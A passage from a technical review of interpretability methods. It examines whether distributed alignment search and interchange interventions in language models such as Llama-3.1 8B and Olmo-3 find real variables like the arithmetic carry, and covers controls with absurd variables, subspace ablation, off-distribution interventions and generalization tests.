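Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule, so its success does no direct harm. The carry is different because the *MIB* benchmark included it as a plausible variable. In the example from *Parasite Features*, copying the carry from 18+11 into 27+64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

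Llama-3.1 8B answers more than 99% of the researchers' addition problems correctly, but a rotation doesn't align well with the carry. Trying a richer map is a reasonable response, because a low linear score may only reflect the limits of the map, as the small recurrent networks with onion codes showed. The researchers tried one with 34,400 training pairs and 1,000 test problems, swapping in the residual stream at the last token. It succeeded, with its best result in layer 20.

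By the usual standard, this result would count as a discovery. The map is linear and only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the model solves the task, and the score was measured on new problems. The site is also in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching because no earlier component can bypass it.

To find out how much the result meant, the researchers kept the carry as the input property but required a change in the carry to shift the answer by a number *n* from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. With *n* = 7, for instance, the same swap should turn 91 into 84. No sensible method of addition does this, yet the richer map reached an accuracy of at least 96.6% for every *n*.

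This is the best evidence in the paper. Arbitrary labels are the usual control for flexible maps, but an analyst can learn little from them about false variables that follow a simple rule. Shifting the answer by 7 is as simple as shifting it by 10, so the comparison is fair, and it gives the real hypothesis no support.

### What the plots show

The researchers also plotted the plane of the two coordinates that the richer map uses. For each point, they took a random test prompt, set its two coordinates to that point, ran the rest of the network, and colored the point by how much the output changed. They then marked where the original prompts lie.

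In the gender plot, masculine and feminine subjects separate along one diagonal, while the verb changes from singular to plural along the other. Both groups start in the region where the output doesn't change. Similarly, in the carry plot, problems with and without a carry separate along one diagonal, and the answer rises or falls by 10 along the other. So when the carry changes in ordinary use, the hidden state moves in a very different direction from the one that changes the answer.

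For comparison, the same map was applied to ordinary subject-verb agreement, where "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are". It worked best at layer 2, where swaps multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 74. In this plot, singular and plural subjects each lie in the region that produces the matching verb, so the direction that separates the inputs also changes the output. The map therefore doesn't produce the diagonal pattern for every variable.

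However, one faithful case is a small sample, and a right angle between two directions doesn't prove that they are unrelated. The gender rule has independent support, because grammatical gender doesn't determine number in English. But a carry does determine the tens digit, so the argument for addition has to rest on the plots, the shifts by other numbers, and the effect of removing the subspace.

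### Removing the aligned subspace

If Llama's answers depend on a variable that it stores only in one subspace, erasing that subspace should make the answers worse. The researchers set both coordinates of the carry alignment to zero and ran the rest of the model.

| Condition | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 99.1% |
| Aligned subspace removed | 98.8% |
| Random two-dimensional subspaces removed, 10 trials | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

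Since 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits produce a carry, losing the carry should have caused far more errors than this, so Llama evidently doesn't depend on the subspace. If the ±0.13 is a standard deviation, though, 98.8% is about 2.5 standard deviations below the random average, so the small drop may be real and the subspace could contribute slightly.

The researchers warn that the small drop doesn't fully establish that Llama doesn't use the subspace, because networks can compensate for missing parts. If another part of the network held a copy of the carry, removing either copy alone might do no damage.

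Removal is still worth doing whenever a swap succeeds, because it shows whether the network needs the site, while a swap shows only that an experimenter can control the answer through it. Neither result is conclusive alone, but an alignment is suspect if it controls the answer almost perfectly and removing it lowers accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Removal can't test the gender rule, because the model doesn't follow that rule and so has no accuracy to lose.

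This doesn't rule out a carry variable in Llama. The paper notes that the model might represent the carry non-linearly, and it might also represent the carry in another layer or at another token.

### How much a plausible variable gains by passing

Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% probability that the network uses the carry and assumes that a true variable always passes the test. A pass raises that probability to 95% if 5% of false variables also pass, but only to 53% if 90% of them do. All nine false versions of the carry rule passed with the richer map in layer 20 of Llama.

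The carry therefore seemed plausible because of how people add on paper, not because of the experiment. That is a reason to test the hypothesis, but the swap provided almost no further evidence for it. A researcher who tests only plausible variables won't notice this problem, because every success will look like a confirmation.

Researchers can test for this by running the same search on a few absurd variables, with the same site, map and number of training pairs. The absurd variables should be about as simple as the sensible one and depend on the same property of the input. If they fail and the sensible variable passes, its score is evidence that the network uses it. Absurd variables would also have helped in the original comparisons between candidate algorithms, where every candidate was at least reasonable.

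The same nine scores for plain rotations would be useful. The carry scores badly with a rotation, which suggests the false versions would too, but GPT-2 medium's result on the gender rule suggests this may vary between models.

### Which pairs would have exposed the carry

Better input pairs from the same task would probably not have exposed the problem. The carry hypothesis predicts that the answer rises by 10 when the source has a carry and the base doesn't, falls by 10 in the opposite case, and otherwise stays the same. A parasite that detects the carry and shifts the answer by 10 produces the same results, so the share of distinguishing pairs is 0 for any sample of sums.

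Some input pairs could still expose a parasite if its discriminative direction tracks the sum of the last digits instead of the carry. That sum is 9 for 4+5, 10 for 5+5 and 18 for 9+9, so a difference of 1 between the first two has to change the answer, while a difference of 8 between the last two has to leave it unchanged. No linear map could meet both requirements with such a direction, and an analyst could test many pairs of both kinds. But the richer map's high accuracy suggests that its direction separates the carry cleanly, in which case it would pass these tests too.

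A different base task might work better, as it did for the months in Llama. The analyst could copy the aligned coordinate from an addition problem into a prompt that only asks the model to repeat the number 46. Repeating a number involves no carry, so a variable specific to addition should have no effect, whereas a general steering direction could change the answer to 56 or 36. A changed answer would not rule out a real carry variable, however, because Llama might process carries with a mechanism that shifts any number by 10.

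The shifts by other numbers avoid that difficulty. They use the same sums, the same site and the same kind of map, and change only the counterfactual labels. An analyst who already has the pairs for a carry experiment can run this check without writing new prompts. In *Parasite Features*, training one map for one layer of Llama took 95 minutes on a single graphics processor, so all nine false rules would take about 14 hours.

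## Whether a variable exists beyond the inputs it was tested on

The false carry rules in Llama worked on sums that the maps hadn't seen in training, but all of those sums added a pair of two-digit numbers. Researchers can also test an alignment on longer numbers, another task, or a hidden state that no prompt would produce, and success means something different in each case.

| New cases | Example for the carry | What success shows | What it leaves open |
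|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh pairs of the same kind | Two-digit sums left out of training | The map didn't just memorize its training pairs | Whether it relies on a peculiarity of these inputs |
| New kinds of input | Longer numbers, sums written in words, or another task | The same coordinates control the output without that peculiarity | Whether the network uses them in ordinary runs |
| Hidden states that no input produces | A coordinate set halfway between "carry" and "no carry" | The algorithm also predicts the response to artificial states | Whether such states matter for ordinary behavior |

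Researchers usually report IIA on new pairs of the same kind as the training pairs. Sutter and colleagues, for instance, scored their maps on a test set with the same structure as the training set. Their non-linear maps reached 100% even in untrained language models, so high IIA on such a test set is only a minimum requirement.

### Two properties that always vary together

A narrow set of inputs can make a network appear to have a variable that it doesn't have. Suppose every prompt begins "Ann and Bob found a mango" and continues with either "Ann gave it to" or "Bob gave it to". The network should answer with the other name. One hypothesis is that a site holds the giver's position, first or second, and another is that it holds the giver's name. Ann is always first in these prompts, so both hypotheses predict the same result for every swap. Replacing the mango with a book creates new input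 pairs, but the predictions are still the same under both hypotheses.

Reversing the names helps only if the swap combines the two orders:

| Base | Source | Answer if the site holds the position | Answer if it holds the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob, Bob gives | Ann and Bob, Ann gives | Bob | Bob |
| Bob and Ann, Ann gives | Bob and Ann, Bob gives | Ann | Ann |
| Bob and Ann, Bob gives | Ann and Bob, Ann gives | Ann | Bob |

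The second row uses a new template. An alignment trained on the old template might still score 1, but that wouldn't favor either claim, even though it would look like good evidence of generalization. In the third row, the giver is first in both prompts but has a different name in each, so the predictions differ. With both orders and both givers, there are 16 base-source pairs, and the two claims disagree on the eight that combine different orders. If the site holds the position, the name hypothesis scores 1 on the original prompts and 0.5 on the full set.

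### Carries in written arithmetic

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, searched for the carry in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as the model wrote out its working. The model's developers released a copy from each stage of its later training, and Dalton used the one made after training on example answers and the final one, made after reinforcement learning.

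The input pairs isolate the carry unusually well. The two problems differ in the carry entering the tens or hundreds column, but their answers have the same digit one column to the right, and changing the carry should alter only one digit of the answer. In an invented example, the base is 1342+2123=3465, where the units don't produce a carry, and the source is 5417+3318=8735, where they do. Copying the source's carry into the base's tens column should change the base's answer to 3475. A site that doesn't affect the answer would score 0, because every swap should change the answer. Copying the source's answer would also fail in this example.

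Dalton trained Boundless DAS, the variant from the Alpaca study, on 1,024 pairs. He used 256 tuning pairs to choose the layer, the token position and the best of three runs, then tested the result on 64 other pairs.

| | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates swapped, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Exact predicted answer on tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
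| Exact predicted answer on held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The held-out scores amount to one success and eight successes in 64 attempts. The scores on the tuning pairs were just as low, so the search never found an alignment that worked on new pairs of the same kind. The held-out scores therefore don't show that a working alignment failed to generalize to other inputs. A rotation of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million free parameters, and it could have fitted 1,024 training pairs without learning a general rule. The size of the subspaces also suggests that the search hadn't isolated anything, since a successful alignment in Alpaca needed only 5–10% of the hidden state.

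Dalton says we can't tell from these results whether the idea of the carry was wrong, the site was poorly chosen or the training failed. The model might also spread the carry over many tokens or store it non-linearly.

His other experiments give some reason to suspect that the swaps were made at the wrong site. At the end of the prompt, probes predicted the incoming carry with 71–74% accuracy, averaged over layers, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the written working, their accuracy was only 57–61%. The swaps also took place in the working, where the carry may be hard to find, though not at exactly the token those probes read.

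The text a model has already written may also make a swap fail, even if the model uses a carry in every column. Dalton blocked the model's attention to parts of its own working and let it continue. Blocking the step that applied a carry did little more damage than blocking a random step. In the final model, blocking both that step and the one before it, which computed the carry, did clearly more damage than blocking a random pair. Dalton suggests that the model can recover a missing carry from nearby text. If so, it could also recover the original carry after a swap, because the swap changes a hidden state but leaves the earlier text in place.

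Swapping more of the state didn't solve this. Dalton replaced the full layer-27 hidden states of the eight tokens before the column, and the model gave the predicted answer on none of the 64 pairs. In a small exploratory sample of naturally written solutions, similar swaps multiplied the odds of the predicted digit by about 1.2 to 1.5, which is weak evidence that they transferred something relevant.

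### Paintings, beliefs and memories

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested new inputs more successfully in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They gave language models short texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." A model has to keep the two colors separate. The same problem arises when Alice believes the cup is green, when it was green yesterday, or when it would be green if things were different.

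Linguists disagree about whether these contexts belong together. Formal semantics usually treats them separately, because belief, time and possibility follow different logical rules. In Gilles Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces, a speaker handles them all the same way, by opening a partial scene and assigning values within it. Steele and colleagues suspected that language models use one internal tag for all these contexts to select the color to read out.

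They trained DAS to find an eight-dimensional subspace that controls the color in one kind of context. They then used the same subspace in the others without further training. A subspace trained on "if things were different", for example, had to work on "Alice believes". They scored the results with a transfer index:

$$\text{transfer index}=\frac{\text{success in other contexts}-\text{success of a random subspace}}{\text{success in the training context}-\text{success of a random subspace}}$$

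An index of 0 means the trained subspace does no better than a random one of the same size, and 1 means it works as well in other contexts as it did in its own. Before the experiment, the researchers decided that 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. In all three models, the subspaces worked every time in their own context, so the table gives only the results for other contexts.

| Model | Average transfer index | Lowest and highest of three runs | Success in other contexts |
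|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.885 | 0.882 and 0.889 | about 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67 and 0.78 | 81–85% |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 79–84% |

Random subspaces succeeded 28–38% of the time, so the raw success rates would have been misleading without this control. In a simpler test with a single direction in Qwen, a random direction produced the desired color 58% of the time.

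The average index passed the threshold in all three models, but Qwen and Falcon each had at least one run below it. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others. These results suggest that the mechanism is largely shared but partly specific to the kind of context.

Two further tests used a wider range of inputs. A subspace trained on statements about the past also controlled statements about the future 81–90% of the time, compared with 27–33% for random subspaces, although this result comes from a single run per model. In Qwen, a subspace trained on one sentence about paintings worked on paraphrases with "shows", "depicts" and "according to" at least 98% of the time.

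A subspace that held the color itself would also carry over between contexts, since green is the same color in a painting and in a belief. Steele and colleagues tested this with source prompts whose painting differed in color from the one in the base. The model should output the source's color if the subspace holds the color, and the color of the base's own painting if it holds the tag. It output the source's color at most 13% of the time. This control is well chosen, and using it for every pair of contexts would strengthen the comparison between them.

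The models had at most three billion parameters, and all the texts were short and artificial. A general direction for "choose the color that isn't real" might also produce much of this transfer. The results make it unlikely that the alignment depends on the words "in the painting", but they provide less evidence that the model uses the same subspace to select colors when nobody intervenes.

### Swaps that leave the natural distribution

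Ordinary swaps can produce artificial hidden states, just as an analyst can by setting a coordinate by hand, as in the earlier example with a value of 1.5. Each swapped coordinate has a value that some input produces, but there may be no input that produces that value together with the rest of the base's state.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with hidden states that fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the state (1,0) with the second coordinate of the state (0,1) gives (1,1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates between natural states will sometimes produce a state outside the natural region, unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

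They also measured the effect in trained models for three common methods, including the version of DAS used on Alpaca. They used *earth mover's distance*, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. In each case, the altered states were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural states were from each other.

Some of these departures are harmless. A change in the nullspace doesn't affect anything later. A departure can also be harmless if the network responds only to the sign of a coordinate. Suppose that coordinate is about 1 when a second coordinate is low and about 3 when the second is high. A swap can combine a value of 1 with a high second coordinate, which never happens naturally, but the network behaves as before because the sign is still positive.

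Other departures activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive for natural inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues give an example of a network with three hidden units that answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise. Each answer has two natural states. The experimenter adds the average difference between the A and B states to each B state, which is a form of steering rather than a swap.

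| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both changes give the answer the experimenter wanted. But the first one works through unit 3, which is never active in an ordinary run, so we can't learn from it how the network normally recognizes A. Similarly, the dormant direction in the three-neuron network changed the output only after an intervention moved it away from 0.

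A hidden pathway can also change the network's behavior on inputs the experiment didn't test. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and an extra input that represents the context. After the change to the first B state, the network still answers A when the context value is low, but it answers C when the value is between 0.75 and 1. Without the intervention, it never answers C in that range. They call this a *dormant behavioral change*. An experimenter who tested only low context values would consider the intervention a success.

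A departure matters if the claim is that the network ordinarily recognizes A in this way, because unit 3 doesn't support that claim. If the aim is only to change the answer to A, it doesn't matter which unit is responsible.

### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty, the *counterfactual latent loss*, to DAS. For each swap, the high-level model determines what value every variable should have afterwards. The experimenter collects natural hidden states with those values and averages them. The penalty grows with both the distance and the angle between the swapped state and this average. A weight controls how much the penalty counts relative to producing the right output.

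In a reproduction of the Alpaca experiment, giving the penalty a small weight brought the swapped states closer to the natural ones without lowering IIA. The researchers then modified the penalty to cover only the coordinates that hold variables, and tested it on a small network with ten artificial classes. Training with the modified penalty alone, instead of the usual objective, reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was 0.999, compared with 0.997 under the usual objective.

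To check whether the alignment carried over to new classes, they also divided the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced one, learned an alignment on one group and tested it on the other. Alignments trained with the penalty did better. This is some evidence that staying close to natural states helps an alignment generalize, though only in an artificial task where the researchers had built in the two relevant features.

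The average can be a poor target. In the example with three hidden units, the average of the two A states activates none of the units, so the network answers B. A penalty that pulled swapped states toward this average would pull them toward the wrong answer. The same problem could arise for months arranged in a circle, since their average lies in the middle. The penalty seems safest when the states that share a value form a single compact group.

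Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably tell harmful departures from harmless ones, and that the penalty reduces both. The penalty might still help against parasite features. The carry alignment in Llama changed the answer by moving the state in a very different direction from the one in which carries naturally move it, and penalizing departures from natural states should make such an alignment harder to learn.

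### Generalization as a reply to the theorem

The theorem on unrestricted alignment maps guarantees that a map exists but, as Sutter and colleagues point out, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on unseen inputs. One possible reply, then, is that an analyst could trust an alignment if it works on inputs very different from its training data.

Steele and colleagues make this argument for their shared tag. They compared a linear map with random subspaces and argue that there would be no reason for an overfitted direction to carry over from one kind of context to another. They also cite a result that wouldn't be expected from overfitting. The model had to follow a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen, a subspace trained to change the color the model reported did so every time but never changed the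 person it chose. A subspace trained to change the person succeeded every time and changed the reported color only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon, where the color subspace also changed the person 49% of the time.

The strength of this reply depends on how new the inputs are. Fresh pairs of the same kind aren't enough, as the results with untrained Pythia models showed. New names were a much better test. The non-linear maps did badly on them, so an analyst who required success on them would have had good reason to reject those alignments.

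The reply doesn't refute the theorem. The map in the proof makes the right prediction for every possible input, including inputs with new names and templates, so no choice of prompts could rule it out. Testing for generalization works because training on a few thousand examples is unlikely to find that map. The analyst has to ask whether a map learned on narrow data works on much broader data, which is a stricter question than whether any suitable map exists. This is reasonable, since only the learned map is useful in practice.

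Parasite features are harder to rule out this way, because both of the directions they combine may work in a wide range of prompts. Many kinds of English sentences have masculine and feminine subjects, and the model has to choose a singular or plural verb in most of them. An alignment between gender and the verb's number could therefore carry over to new templates even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb. New inputs help only if they change the relation between the two directions, or if the proposed variable should have no effect on those inputs.

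### What a failure to carry over means

A variable may still exist when a fixed alignment fails on new inputs. The network may store it elsewhere for those inputs, or the alignment may have relied on a coincidence in the old ones. The network may also be unable to do the new task. Pythia-2.8b, for example, performed near chance when applying the rule about Anna and Ben, so Steele and colleagues drew no conclusion from its swaps.

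*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) shows how much the result of an interchange can depend on the site. Its experiments used language models that infer a task, such as putting words in capitals, from a few examples in the prompt. A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy, but replacing the hidden state at one token with its value from another task's prompt never made the model switch tasks, at any of 28 layers. Replacing the layer-8 states at the examples' output positions together made it switch up to 96% of the time. An analyst who tried only single-token replacements would have wrongly concluded that the model had no task variable to change.

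In the second experiment, only seven of 56 task pairs reached a success rate of 50%, and 40 stayed below 10%. The successful pairs came from tasks with similar output formats, such as capitalizing a word and repeating it, while judging sentiment and finding antonyms almost never worked. Random source states and shuffled positions gave 0%, so the successes didn't come from merely disturbing the model. This pattern suggests that these positions hold the output format more than the task identity. The failed transfers here are good evidence against the original description of the variable, because the same intervention worked elsewhere.

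Steele and colleagues found a similarly informative failure when they compared questions about what Alice believes now with questions about what she used to believe. A subspace at the token naming the color carried over between the two at least 90% of the time, compared with 3% for a random subspace. At the token where the question specifies which belief it is about, each subspace controlled its own belief every time and never the other. Since the model answered both kinds of question and both subspaces worked in their own context, the failure to transfer is evidence against one shared tag for past and present beliefs, but not against tags in general.

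Learning a new alignment on the new inputs can help to separate these cases. If it succeeds where the old one failed, the variable may be present in both settings but stored differently. However, if the alignment map is flexible, both searches could have found a false variable, so success after retraining is much weaker evidence than success with the original alignment unchanged.
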